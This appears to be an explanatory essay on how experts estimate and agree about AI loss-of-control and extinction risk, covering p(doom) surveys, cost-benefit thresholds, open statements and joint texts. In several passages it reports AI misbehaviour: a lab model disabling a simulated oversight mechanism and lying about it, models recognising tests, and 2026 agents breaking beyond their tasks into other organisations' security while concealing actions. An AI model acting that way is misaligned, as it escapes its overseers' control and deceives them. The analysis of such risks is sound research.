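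Mathematical models give this intuition limited support. The 2025 edition summarizes results suggesting that most of the goals a highly capable system could acquire in training would lead it to undermine control. Some of the key models assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalizing from the training data is equally likely. In real training, developers reward some behavior and penalize other behavior, so the share of possible goals that would be dangerous is a poor guide to the chance that a system will acquire a dangerous one. The models also rely on the notion of an AI system's "goals", which researchers can't yet observe directly in general-purpose systems.

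Training has gone wrong in this way in small-scale experiments. In one study, people with little time rated AI-written summaries, and training on their ratings made the summaries more convincing but less accurate. Some contained fake quotations that the raters took for real. In another study, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for collecting a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system kept going to the old place.

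However, human feedback has greatly reduced some unwanted behavior, such as offensive output, and errors like the coin-collector's usually become rarer with more varied training examples. The 2025 edition calls the evidence mixed on whether these problems will get easier or harder as AI improves. Nobody has comparable evidence about aliens and radio signals, so Ng's comparison leaves out the reason the experiments give people to keep the possibility of losing control open. The experiments don't provide a probability, though.

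Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has a different objection. He has dismissed warnings about AI's threat to humanity as nonsense, but his argument is largely about timing. In 2024 he wrote that people need the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they urgently work out how to control systems much smarter than themselves. He compared the worry to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that would carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at near the speed of sound. Such aircraft were possible, and engineers made them safe by improving real aircraft over decades.

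LeCun can accept that loss of control is possible in principle and deny that it is worth acting on now. His comparison with aviation holds only if the dangerous systems are far away and there is time to correct mistakes as they appear. Engineers could build better airliners after early ones crashed, but in the most severe loss-of-control scenarios, by definition, people don't get another attempt. The 2025 edition says that if progress is extremely rapid and systems hide their flaws, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to do the necessary research. How much weight this deserves depends on how soon such systems could arrive, and the experts disagree about that too.

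### Who has to prove what

Critics also complain that "cannot be ruled out" shifts the burden of proof. The person who makes a surprising claim normally has to support it, but here the skeptic apparently has to prove that something will never happen, which no one can do.

The complaint is right about what to believe, because failing to rule out loss of control doesn't make it probable, and a writer shouldn't imply that it does. Rules about what people may do often work differently. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and regulators don't have to prove that it is harmful. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio proposed the same approach for AI. He called for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and he named medicine, aviation and nuclear energy as precedents.

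The comparison has a serious weakness, because drug companies can meet their burden through accepted clinical trials with defined outcomes, while no current test would demonstrate that a highly capable AI agent is safe. The 2026 edition also reports that some models now recognize when they are being tested. If regulators required proof of safety now, they would in effect ban the most capable systems. Some supporters would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly. A requirement to pass specified tests and report accidents would be much easier to meet, though meeting it would be weaker evidence of safety.

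### Small chances of enormous losses

Bengio has said that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is unacceptable. On this view, the disagreement over p(doom) matters much less than it seems, because urgent action is justified at either 2% or 20%.

The standard objection to multiplying probabilities by stakes is called *Pascal's mugging*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the example in a short dialogue two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward. However small the probability that he is telling the truth, some reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, so the rule seems to let anyone take Pascal's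 wallet by promising enough.

If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, then saying that it "cannot be ruled out" could justify any expense to prevent it. The same reasoning would also justify contradictory policies. Slowing AI down might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic from killing everyone, and nobody can rule that out either.

Pascal's reasoning fails when the probability is so small, and so poorly supported, that only the size of the prize matters. A 1% chance is not that small. People reasonably insure their houses against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If Bengio's 1% is a reasonable estimate, the objection does not apply. But "cannot be ruled out" is compatible with both 1% and one in a billion, so a writer who uses the phrase alone has no answer to a critic who assumes one in a billion.

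Some writers on precaution do not multiply probability by harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that stronger versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because precautions have dangers of their own and so the principle would forbid them too.

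The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to meet this kind of objection in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Borrowing from John Rawls, he argued that choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome is reasonable when decision makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic, which excludes the mugger and the aliens.

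AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The 2026 edition calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous", so reliable probabilities are missing, and extinction is an unacceptable outcome. But many people care a great deal about the potential gains from advanced AI, such as cures for diseases that will otherwise kill them. Gardiner's principle therefore strongly supports precautions that preserve most of AI's benefits, and gives weaker support to a long halt. The principle also requires threats to be realistic, so the case for precaution still depends on evidence.

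### A worked example with invented costs

We can calculate which probability estimates would justify which precautions. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *r* the fraction by which the precaution reduces the risk. The precaution prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking if that is more than *C*. This means *p* must be above a decision threshold of *C*/(*rL*).

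The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody should quote them as estimates. Suppose the catastrophe kills all 8 billion people and we value each life at $1 million, which makes *L* $8 quadrillion. Consider two precautions:

- A research program costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by 1%, for example from 5% to 4.95%. It pays if *p* is above 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000.
- A slowdown costs $5 trillion, mostly in delayed benefits, and cuts the risk by 10%, for example from 5% to 4.5%. It pays if *p* is above 0.625%, or 1 in 160.

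The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave 0.4%, which is 32 times the threshold for the research program but below the one for the slowdown. The median specialist gave 3%, which is above both thresholds, as are the medians of the AI Impacts surveys and the lowest answer at the Summit on Existential Security, 5%. Estimates of one in a million, or zero, are below both, so here even an enormous loss doesn't justify either policy at those probabilities.

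About three quarters of the estimates in the 2024 AI Impacts survey were above the threshold for the slowdown, but only 34% of respondents preferred slower progress. The questions don't match exactly, but many respondents probably think that a slowdown would cost more than $5 trillion or reduce the risk by less than 10%. Their probability estimates are not enough to predict their views on policy.

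The effect of a precaution is the hardest input to estimate. If *r* is unknown, one can instead calculate how large it must be for each precaution to be worthwhile.

| Estimate of *p* | Who gave it | Smallest worthwhile *r*, $10 billion research program | Smallest worthwhile *r*, $5 trillion slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Low end of the 2022 tournament | None | None |
| 0.4% | Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.03% | 16% |
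| 1% | Lower quartile, AI Impacts 2024 | 0.013% | 6% |
| 3% | Median specialist, 2022 | 0.004% | 2% |
| 10% | Median, AI Impacts 2024 | 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 25% | Median summit attendee, 2026 | 0.0005% | 0.25% |

The research program is easy to justify because, even if *p* is 0.4%, it only has to remove about one part in 3,000 of the risk. The case for the slowdown depends on whether it would work, and it could backfire, for example by giving the lead to a less careful developer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it cuts the risk by 10% and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The average reduction is 2%, and the threshold rises to about 3.1%, just above the median specialist's estimate. If the two outcomes are equally likely, no value of *p* justifies the slowdown. If it is more likely to backfire than to help, a higher *p* is a reason against it.

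People's values for *p* and *r* may also be connected. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely because the alignment problem is almost impossible to solve may also think that $10 billion of research would achieve very little.

The result is also very sensitive to *L*. U.S. government agencies value a life saved at more than $10 million in their cost-benefit analyses. Using that figure would lower both thresholds at least tenfold and put the median superforecaster's estimate above the threshold for the slowdown. If we instead included future generations, and so counted a thousand times as many people, the threshold for the slowdown would fall to 1 in 160,000 and the threshold for the research program to 1 in 8 million. The decision would then depend almost entirely on how many unborn people we chose to count, and Pascal's mugging would again be a serious objection.

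The AI Impacts figure includes disempowerment that people might survive, so it is a mistake to multiply the whole 10% by 8 billion deaths. Writers who use this kind of calculation should show the result for more than one value of *r*.

### Do the 2026 incidents change the claim?

Before 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems might undermine human control came from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about it. In February 2026, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The 2026 edition, published the same day, more cautiously reported that researchers had seen rudimentary forms of the relevant capabilities, but that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

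In the summer of 2026, three leading AI developers disclosed that their models had gone beyond the tasks they were given in tests and broken through other organizations' digital security. Some observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in two of the three companies' cases (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*). In September, the UN panel announced a brief assessing one of the incidents (United Nations, 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*).

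Researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a harmful goal or tendency, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio, speaking as co-chair, said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This change weakens the argument that the danger is pure speculation.

The incidents still fell far short of what the International AI Safety Report means by loss of control. Its 2026 edition reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and here people stopped the agents. The incidents don't show that an agent can keep itself running for months while capable people try to shut it down. The UN panel uses a looser definition, in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", and the agents' behavior arguably comes close to meeting it. A headline that "loss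 of control has already happened" could therefore be defensible under the UN panel's definition but badly wrong under the report's.

In its brief, the panel neither predicted severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. Two days later, speaking in his own name, Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". A writer can quote either statement but shouldn't attribute Bengio's stronger one to the panel.

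Calling the incidents *precursors*, meaning events that come before a disaster and warn of it, is a judgment about what would come next, which no one has measured. In the nuclear industry, the word has a fairly strict meaning. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts a fault at a power plant as a precursor if it raises the chance of core damage by at least about one in a million, which engineers calculate from detailed models of everything else that would have to fail. Nobody has such a model for AI, and the 2026 edition lists a lack of detailed threat modeling among the main gaps in the evidence.

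How much the incidents should change someone's probability estimate depends on why they happened. The panel's immediate explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing. If careless security was the cause, the incidents are weak evidence that AI is heading for a catastrophe, because carelessness would produce incidents like these either way. If the training methods are at fault, better security would not fix the underlying problem, and the same tendency could reappear in more capable systems.

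Suppose a person thinks such incidents are three times as likely in a world where AI eventually causes a catastrophe as in one where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, learning of them should triple the odds she gives to a catastrophe. An estimate of 0.4% would rise to about 1.2%, past the threshold for the slowdown in the worked example. If she thinks the incidents are only 1.2 times as likely, her estimate would rise to about 0.5% and stay below the threshold. Someone who started at one in a million would reach three in a million at most, and could still reasonably turn down both precautions.

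## Agreement reached by discussion, negotiation or signature

Surveys sometimes find agreement among experts who did not set out to agree. Experts also seek agreement deliberately, by signing a text, debating opponents or writing something together. When their probability estimates differ, they usually reach agreement by leaving something out or making it conditional, so anyone who cites the agreement needs to know what was left out and what conditions apply.

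### Twenty-two words

The best-known joint text on AI risk is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on May 30, 2023. In a single sentence of 22 words, its signers declare that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction "should be a global priority alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

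The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the text short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He said that proposing "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

Hendrycks also thought that many people in the field worried about extinction but admitted it only in private. A researcher may keep quiet because she believes her colleagues would think her eccentric, and they may keep quiet for the same reason. According to its introduction, the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A list of names can do this even if the sentence above it is vague.

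Signing the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk commits a person to roughly two claims, that AI poses some risk of human extinction and that reducing this risk should be a global priority. People with very different estimates of the risk can accept both. The statement gives no timeframe, so one signer may be thinking of 2030 and another of 2130. It also doesn't include a remedy.

The statement doesn't name a cause either. A few weeks later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers into malicious use, races between AI developers, accidents within organizations, and AI systems that escape control. Someone who fears only malicious use could sign the statement, so it is poor evidence that its signers expect loss of control.

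The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gives readers some sense of scale, but "alongside" can mean that the risks are equally important or only that they belong on the same list. Even fairly skeptical forecasters might accept the first reading if they considered only extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 0.07% chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with about 0.4% for AI. But governments try to prevent nuclear war mainly because it could kill hundreds of millions of people, whether or not humanity survived. Ranking the two dangers by expected deaths this century could therefore give a different answer from ranking them by the chance of extinction.

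The Center for AI Safety resolved the statement's ambiguity in its own publicity. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the release quotes Hendrycks as wanting "the same level of effort" for AI as for nuclear risks. Someone who signed because they thought AI belonged on the statement's list of risks had not agreed to either claim.

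### A signer who didn't believe the headline

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the statement and was surprised by the news coverage, most of which said experts were warning of extinction. Two days after the statement was published, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*: "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction."

He had read the sentence as putting AI in "the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as risks that deserve serious attention without panic. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and concluded that he should stop signing group statements.

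Schneier was responsible for his misreading, since the word is hard to miss, but his mistake shows how little one can infer from a signature. Supporters of a short text tend to fill its gaps with their own views, and journalists then fill them with something more dramatic. Nobody knows how many other signers read the statement in a similar way. A survey asking each signer for a probability, a date and a preferred policy would have been more informative, though many of the executives would probably have declined to answer.

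Writers can avoid most of the problem by reporting what people did instead of guessing what they believe. For example, "hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority" is accurate even though Schneier, who signed it, does not believe AI could wipe out humanity. Writing that they "believe AI could wipe out humanity" would misrepresent him.

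### People who did not sign

The press release noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, who led AI research there, wrote on Twitter at the time that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet. He was objecting more to the statement's ranking of AI risk than to the possibility of danger, so deleting the references to pandemics and nuclear war might have made the text slightly easier for him to accept. He probably still would not have signed, because he thought the whole discussion was premature.

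A missing name doesn't always indicate disagreement, and outsiders can't tell whether someone refused to sign or never replied unless the refusal is public. Elon Musk had warned of the dangers of AI for years and had signed a letter about it two months earlier, but he was not among the first signers of the May statement. Commenters on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the text, guessed that the organizers had failed to reach him or had left him out because he was controversial.

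Andrew Ng explained his disagreement in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers. He wrote that he respected the scientists who had signed but did not understand their concern. He wanted a conversation about realistic risks, and their 22-word statement did not describe a mechanism he could examine.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, made a more detailed case against the statement. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. The pandemic was still going on, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had probably begun. By contrast, they suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a major scientific advance. If so, in their view, harms AI was already causing, such as greater inequality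 and more power for unscrupulous governments and companies, should come first.

Their guess about the signers may have been right in 2023. Leaving something out to make a statement easier to sign also makes it harder to defend. The guess was possible only because the text gave no date, and the signers couldn't refute it as a group because they hadn't agreed on one.

Lazar and his co-authors also objected to some of the signers. They thought AI executives would strengthen their own position by asking for rules against future rogue systems, and they were wary of people who wanted to profit from bringing fire and "be trusted as the firefighters". Most of the signers were academics with no AI company to protect, so self-interest can't explain the statement as a whole. It is a more plausible motive for the executives, but what they said could still be true.

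The Center for AI Safety answered the complaint about neglected harms in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. It listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as further risks that society must address, and argued that one remedy can often reduce several of them. For example, making developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause would cover both copyright infringement and AI assistance with chemical weapons.

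This reply is reasonable on liability but weaker where the remedies compete for resources. For example, a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose between auditing hiring software and testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Liability also appears in the newsletter but not in the statement, so the Center could not claim that Altman or Hinton had endorsed it.

As for the missing remedy, Hendrycks's defense was that adding remedies would have cost support. There is some evidence for this.

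### Asking for a pause or a ban

In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that, unlike the extinction statement, named a remedy. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders urged AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The institute went much further in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

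| Text | Request | Signers at launch | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause on the most powerful systems | Over 1,000 | None signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Over 350 | All three signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Conditional ban | Over 800 | None signed |

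Signature counts mostly reflect who could sign and how carefully the organizers checked, so they are weak evidence about whether specific demands deter signers. Both of the more demanding texts started with more signers than the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the October 2025 text later passed 100,000 signatures. But the Center concentrated on experts and public figures and verified them by email or in person, while the pause letter briefly carried the names of people who had never signed it, including LeCun.

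The range of signers is more informative. Signers of the October 2025 statement included Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They were probably the most politically diverse of the three groups of signers. The heads of the companies that would have to obey the ban did not sign, and Roose notes that the pause letter also had few signatures from the leading laboratories. The executives were willing to sign a text that asked nothing specific of them, while supporting policies of their own choosing. Altman, for instance, favored government licenses for the developers of the most capable models.

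Hinton's record shows that who signs a text depends on more than its content. He did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause, but he did sign the extinction statement and later the call for a ban, which was far more drastic than the pause. He was working at Google when the pause letter appeared in March 2023, and he left that spring to speak more freely. Opinions also changed as AI improved, and comparing three texts from different months can't separate these effects.

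Surveys test more cleanly whether support falls as demands grow, because the same people answer both questions. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, more than twice as many researchers wanted more safety research as preferred slower progress, the more demanding option. The open letters show that the lost support can be concentrated among the people with the most power to carry out the demand.

The wording also deals with disagreement by setting a condition for lifting the ban. Someone who thinks researchers will soon learn to control superintelligence can expect a short ban, and someone who thinks they never will can expect a permanent one. Both can sign without discussing how likely a catastrophe is. The difficulty comes later, when someone has to decide whether the scientific consensus exists. The text doesn't settle whether there would be broad consensus if most researchers put the chance of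 losing control at 1% and a sizable minority put it at 30%, and the signers would probably give different answers.

### Eight weeks of argument

Shared claims would matter much less if experts could reach similar estimates through discussion. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they could. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

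The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts on AI or related fields. Everyone in the concerned group was an expert on AI or a related field. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

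Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than in the AI Impacts surveys. It covered human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which people lived comfortably under the permanent control of AI systems would not have counted.

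| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. This fall is weak evidence of persuasion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

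Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well, because each group could summarize the other's arguments accurately. The groups started from different assumptions about the world. Skeptics thought big changes usually happen slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents.

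The institute also looked for *cruxes*, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the skeptics would become more worried, because they wanted real demonstrations instead of theory. If not, the concerned group would be reassured, because several more years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Yet learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Writers therefore have little reason to expect the experts to settle on one number by 2030.

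The two groups agreed much more closely on some other forecasts:

- The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.
- Over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40% for a set of severe outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

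The second result is easy to misrepresent. "Skeptics and worried experts both see at least a 30% chance that AI will do severe harm to humanity" is nearly accurate, but most readers would assume it referred to their own lifetimes. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over a thousand years, the chance before 2100 would be only about 2.3%, while the concerned group put most of their probability before that date. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

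Many participants in both groups were humble about their long-term forecasts, so similar numbers from the two groups may reflect similar uncertainty more than similar expectations. But the numbers do show that many of the skeptics had no confidence that things would go well in the end.

Some skeptics also objected to being called unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. These remarks may not represent the group, whose median for existential catastrophe was about an eighth of 1%. The remarks support the idea that people can agree on action while their estimates differ greatly, but the study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common this attitude is among AI experts.

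For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. A public list of names, such as the one on the extinction statement, can therefore influence experts as well as the public, and a signature like Schneier's misleads them.

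### Experts who revise their answers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used a larger panel and a more structured process. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Assuming governments and companies take no additional precautions, 18 of the 24 risks were above 10%. Dangerous AI capabilities were highest, at 21.5%, just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. Five risks stayed above 10% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts.

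These numbers depend heavily on the low threshold for a catastrophe, which was any of a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, a global collapse of democracy or a worldwide loss of privacy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and few people would call it a catastrophe for humanity. If an expert added up losses over the five years, fraud costing $20 billion a year worldwide would have qualified.

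The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. Testers said this was too low, partly because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. For comparison, the researchers cite forecasting tournaments whose definition required around 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The forecasters were different people, so the definition can't explain the whole difference in estimates, but it probably explains much of it.

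A broad definition also lets experts agree on a percentage while imagining different events. For the risk that AI systems pursue their own goals, one expert described a virus that escapes from an AI-run laboratory and kills humanity. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller economic and social damage. Both would have given their estimates on the same scale.

The panel's 10% is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, so it isn't a consensus in the usual sense. The researchers report that the panel disagreed most about extreme outcomes, and sharply about the likelihood of a catastrophe. Some of the 18 risks are also close to the 10% threshold. The estimate for false information was 12.8%, with a margin of error from 8.9% to 18.1%, and the researchers warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the threshold.

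The universities' publicity shortens such findings. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, describes "at least a 10 per cent chance" of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That is the chance that at least one of these happens, so a journalist who kept only the first would report a 10% chance of a million deaths, which the panel never estimated.

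Noetel's "at least" is defensible, since the chance of some AI catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely kind. But it would be a mistake to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. A single AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under two of them. If each risk had a 10% chance, assuming independence would give about an 85% chance that at least one happens. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures into one because of this overlap.

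The panel agreed more firmly about who should act. The researchers counted responsibility ratings as consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most matched it exactly. Ratings for developers of general-purpose AI met this standard for most of the 24 risks, typically at "highly" or "primarily" responsible. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings for most risks.

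Not everyone accepted this. One expert compared AI to knives and argued that if we hold manufacturers more responsible than users for stabbings, we will end up with blunt knives. But an expert doesn't need a probability of catastrophe to decide who should prevent one, so the result on responsibility is a better source of shared claims than the 10% figures:

In a 2025 study, AI risk specialists largely agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high degree of responsibility for preventing harm from it.

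The sentence needs the words "risk specialists" because nearly all the panelists had at least two years of relevant experience with AI risks, and some had nominated themselves. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies, so the study doesn't show that the companies accept this responsibility.

### Opponents who wrote a text together

In April 2025, two widely read publications made opposite predictions about AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within about two years. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. Narayanan was one of the three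 critics of the extinction statement in 2023.

That November, members of both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk*. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the alignment problem is unsolved and that *strong AGI*, roughly AI that can do almost everything a person can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The *AI 2027* team accepted that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, that it may go on failing at mundane tasks, and that strong AGI may not arrive this decade.

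Neither side had to change its forecast much to accept these points, because the most important ones are conditional. The teams still disagree about how likely the condition is. In a hypothetical example, one person gives strong AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does, so her estimate of catastrophe by this route is 35%. Another person puts those chances at 5% and 20%, for an estimate of 1%. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of 35, but their estimates of the risk if strong AGI arrives within ten years differ by a factor of only 2.5.

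A message that quotes only the totals leaves out the point on which the two people are closest and the main source of their disagreement, which is about timing and could shrink as the years pass.

The joint text contains more practical advice than the extinction statement. The authors agreed that AI systems shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems, that transparency and auditing are beneficial, and that governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that a secret *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Most of these measures take fairly little money or effort, so they make sense even to someone who thinks the danger is small. The list doesn't include a pause or a ban, which the two teams would have found much harder to agree on.

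The authors also avoided the problem Schneier had, because people who negotiate a text know what they mean by it. But their agreement was narrow, since only a handful of people took part, and many experts on both sides might reject points that these authors accepted. It is accurate to write "Authors who disagree sharply about how fast AI will advance agree that alignment is unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion." Replacing "authors" with "experts on both sides of the debate" would overstate their support.

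## Should a message open with a probability figure?

One alarming percentage usually gets more attention than a negotiated text. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his warning became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger backed it with his estimate of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Many people saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as advertising for Anthropic before its IPO. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while other people think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

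The number also made the claim sound better supported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the 10% "sounds scientific", as if Hubinger knew something others didn't. Even while examining the figure, she gave its timeframe as 2030, although Hubinger had written "within the next decade".

### Several numbers under one name

Sources give different figures for Geoffrey Hinton's p(doom). *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts it above 50%, while Axios puts it between 10% and 20%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

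All three figures can be accurate. The highest is Hinton's own assessment, before he adjusts for the views of less worried colleagues, and the BBC figure covers only the next decade.

In 2024, Isaac King used this kind of ambiguity to argue that people who worry about AI should stop saying "p(doom)". He pointed out that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI *ever* kills everyone, while other people include nuclear war and climate change. King also thought that explicit probabilities seem strange to most people, so when someone uses a strange number to support a strange claim, listeners reject both. His third complaint was that worried people had come to use the term to recognize each other, and opponents used it to mock them as "doomers".

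King suggested telling a general audience "It's risky" or "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." He said this was all speculation based on a lot of arguing on Twitter.

One reader replied that such phrases invite the answer that every technology is risky and we are still alive, which is hard to rebut without probabilities. King responded that the other person would then have brought up probability first. That is reasonable advice about how to open, but the writer still needs a number ready to give next. The same reader thought that believing AI might kill everyone was a much more obvious badge than the term, and King answered that people react to short phrases more than to ideas, but neither had data.

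King's advice for people who understand probability was to describe the exact event. His point about ambiguity is therefore a good reason to drop the abbreviation, but a full sentence such as "Hubinger puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%" avoids most of the problem.

Yudkowsky also dislikes the term "p(doom)". The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his objections. He wants to know the probability given some course of action, notes that people with the same number may have very different ideas of how the world works, and thinks most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully. He says that socially the figure works like "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

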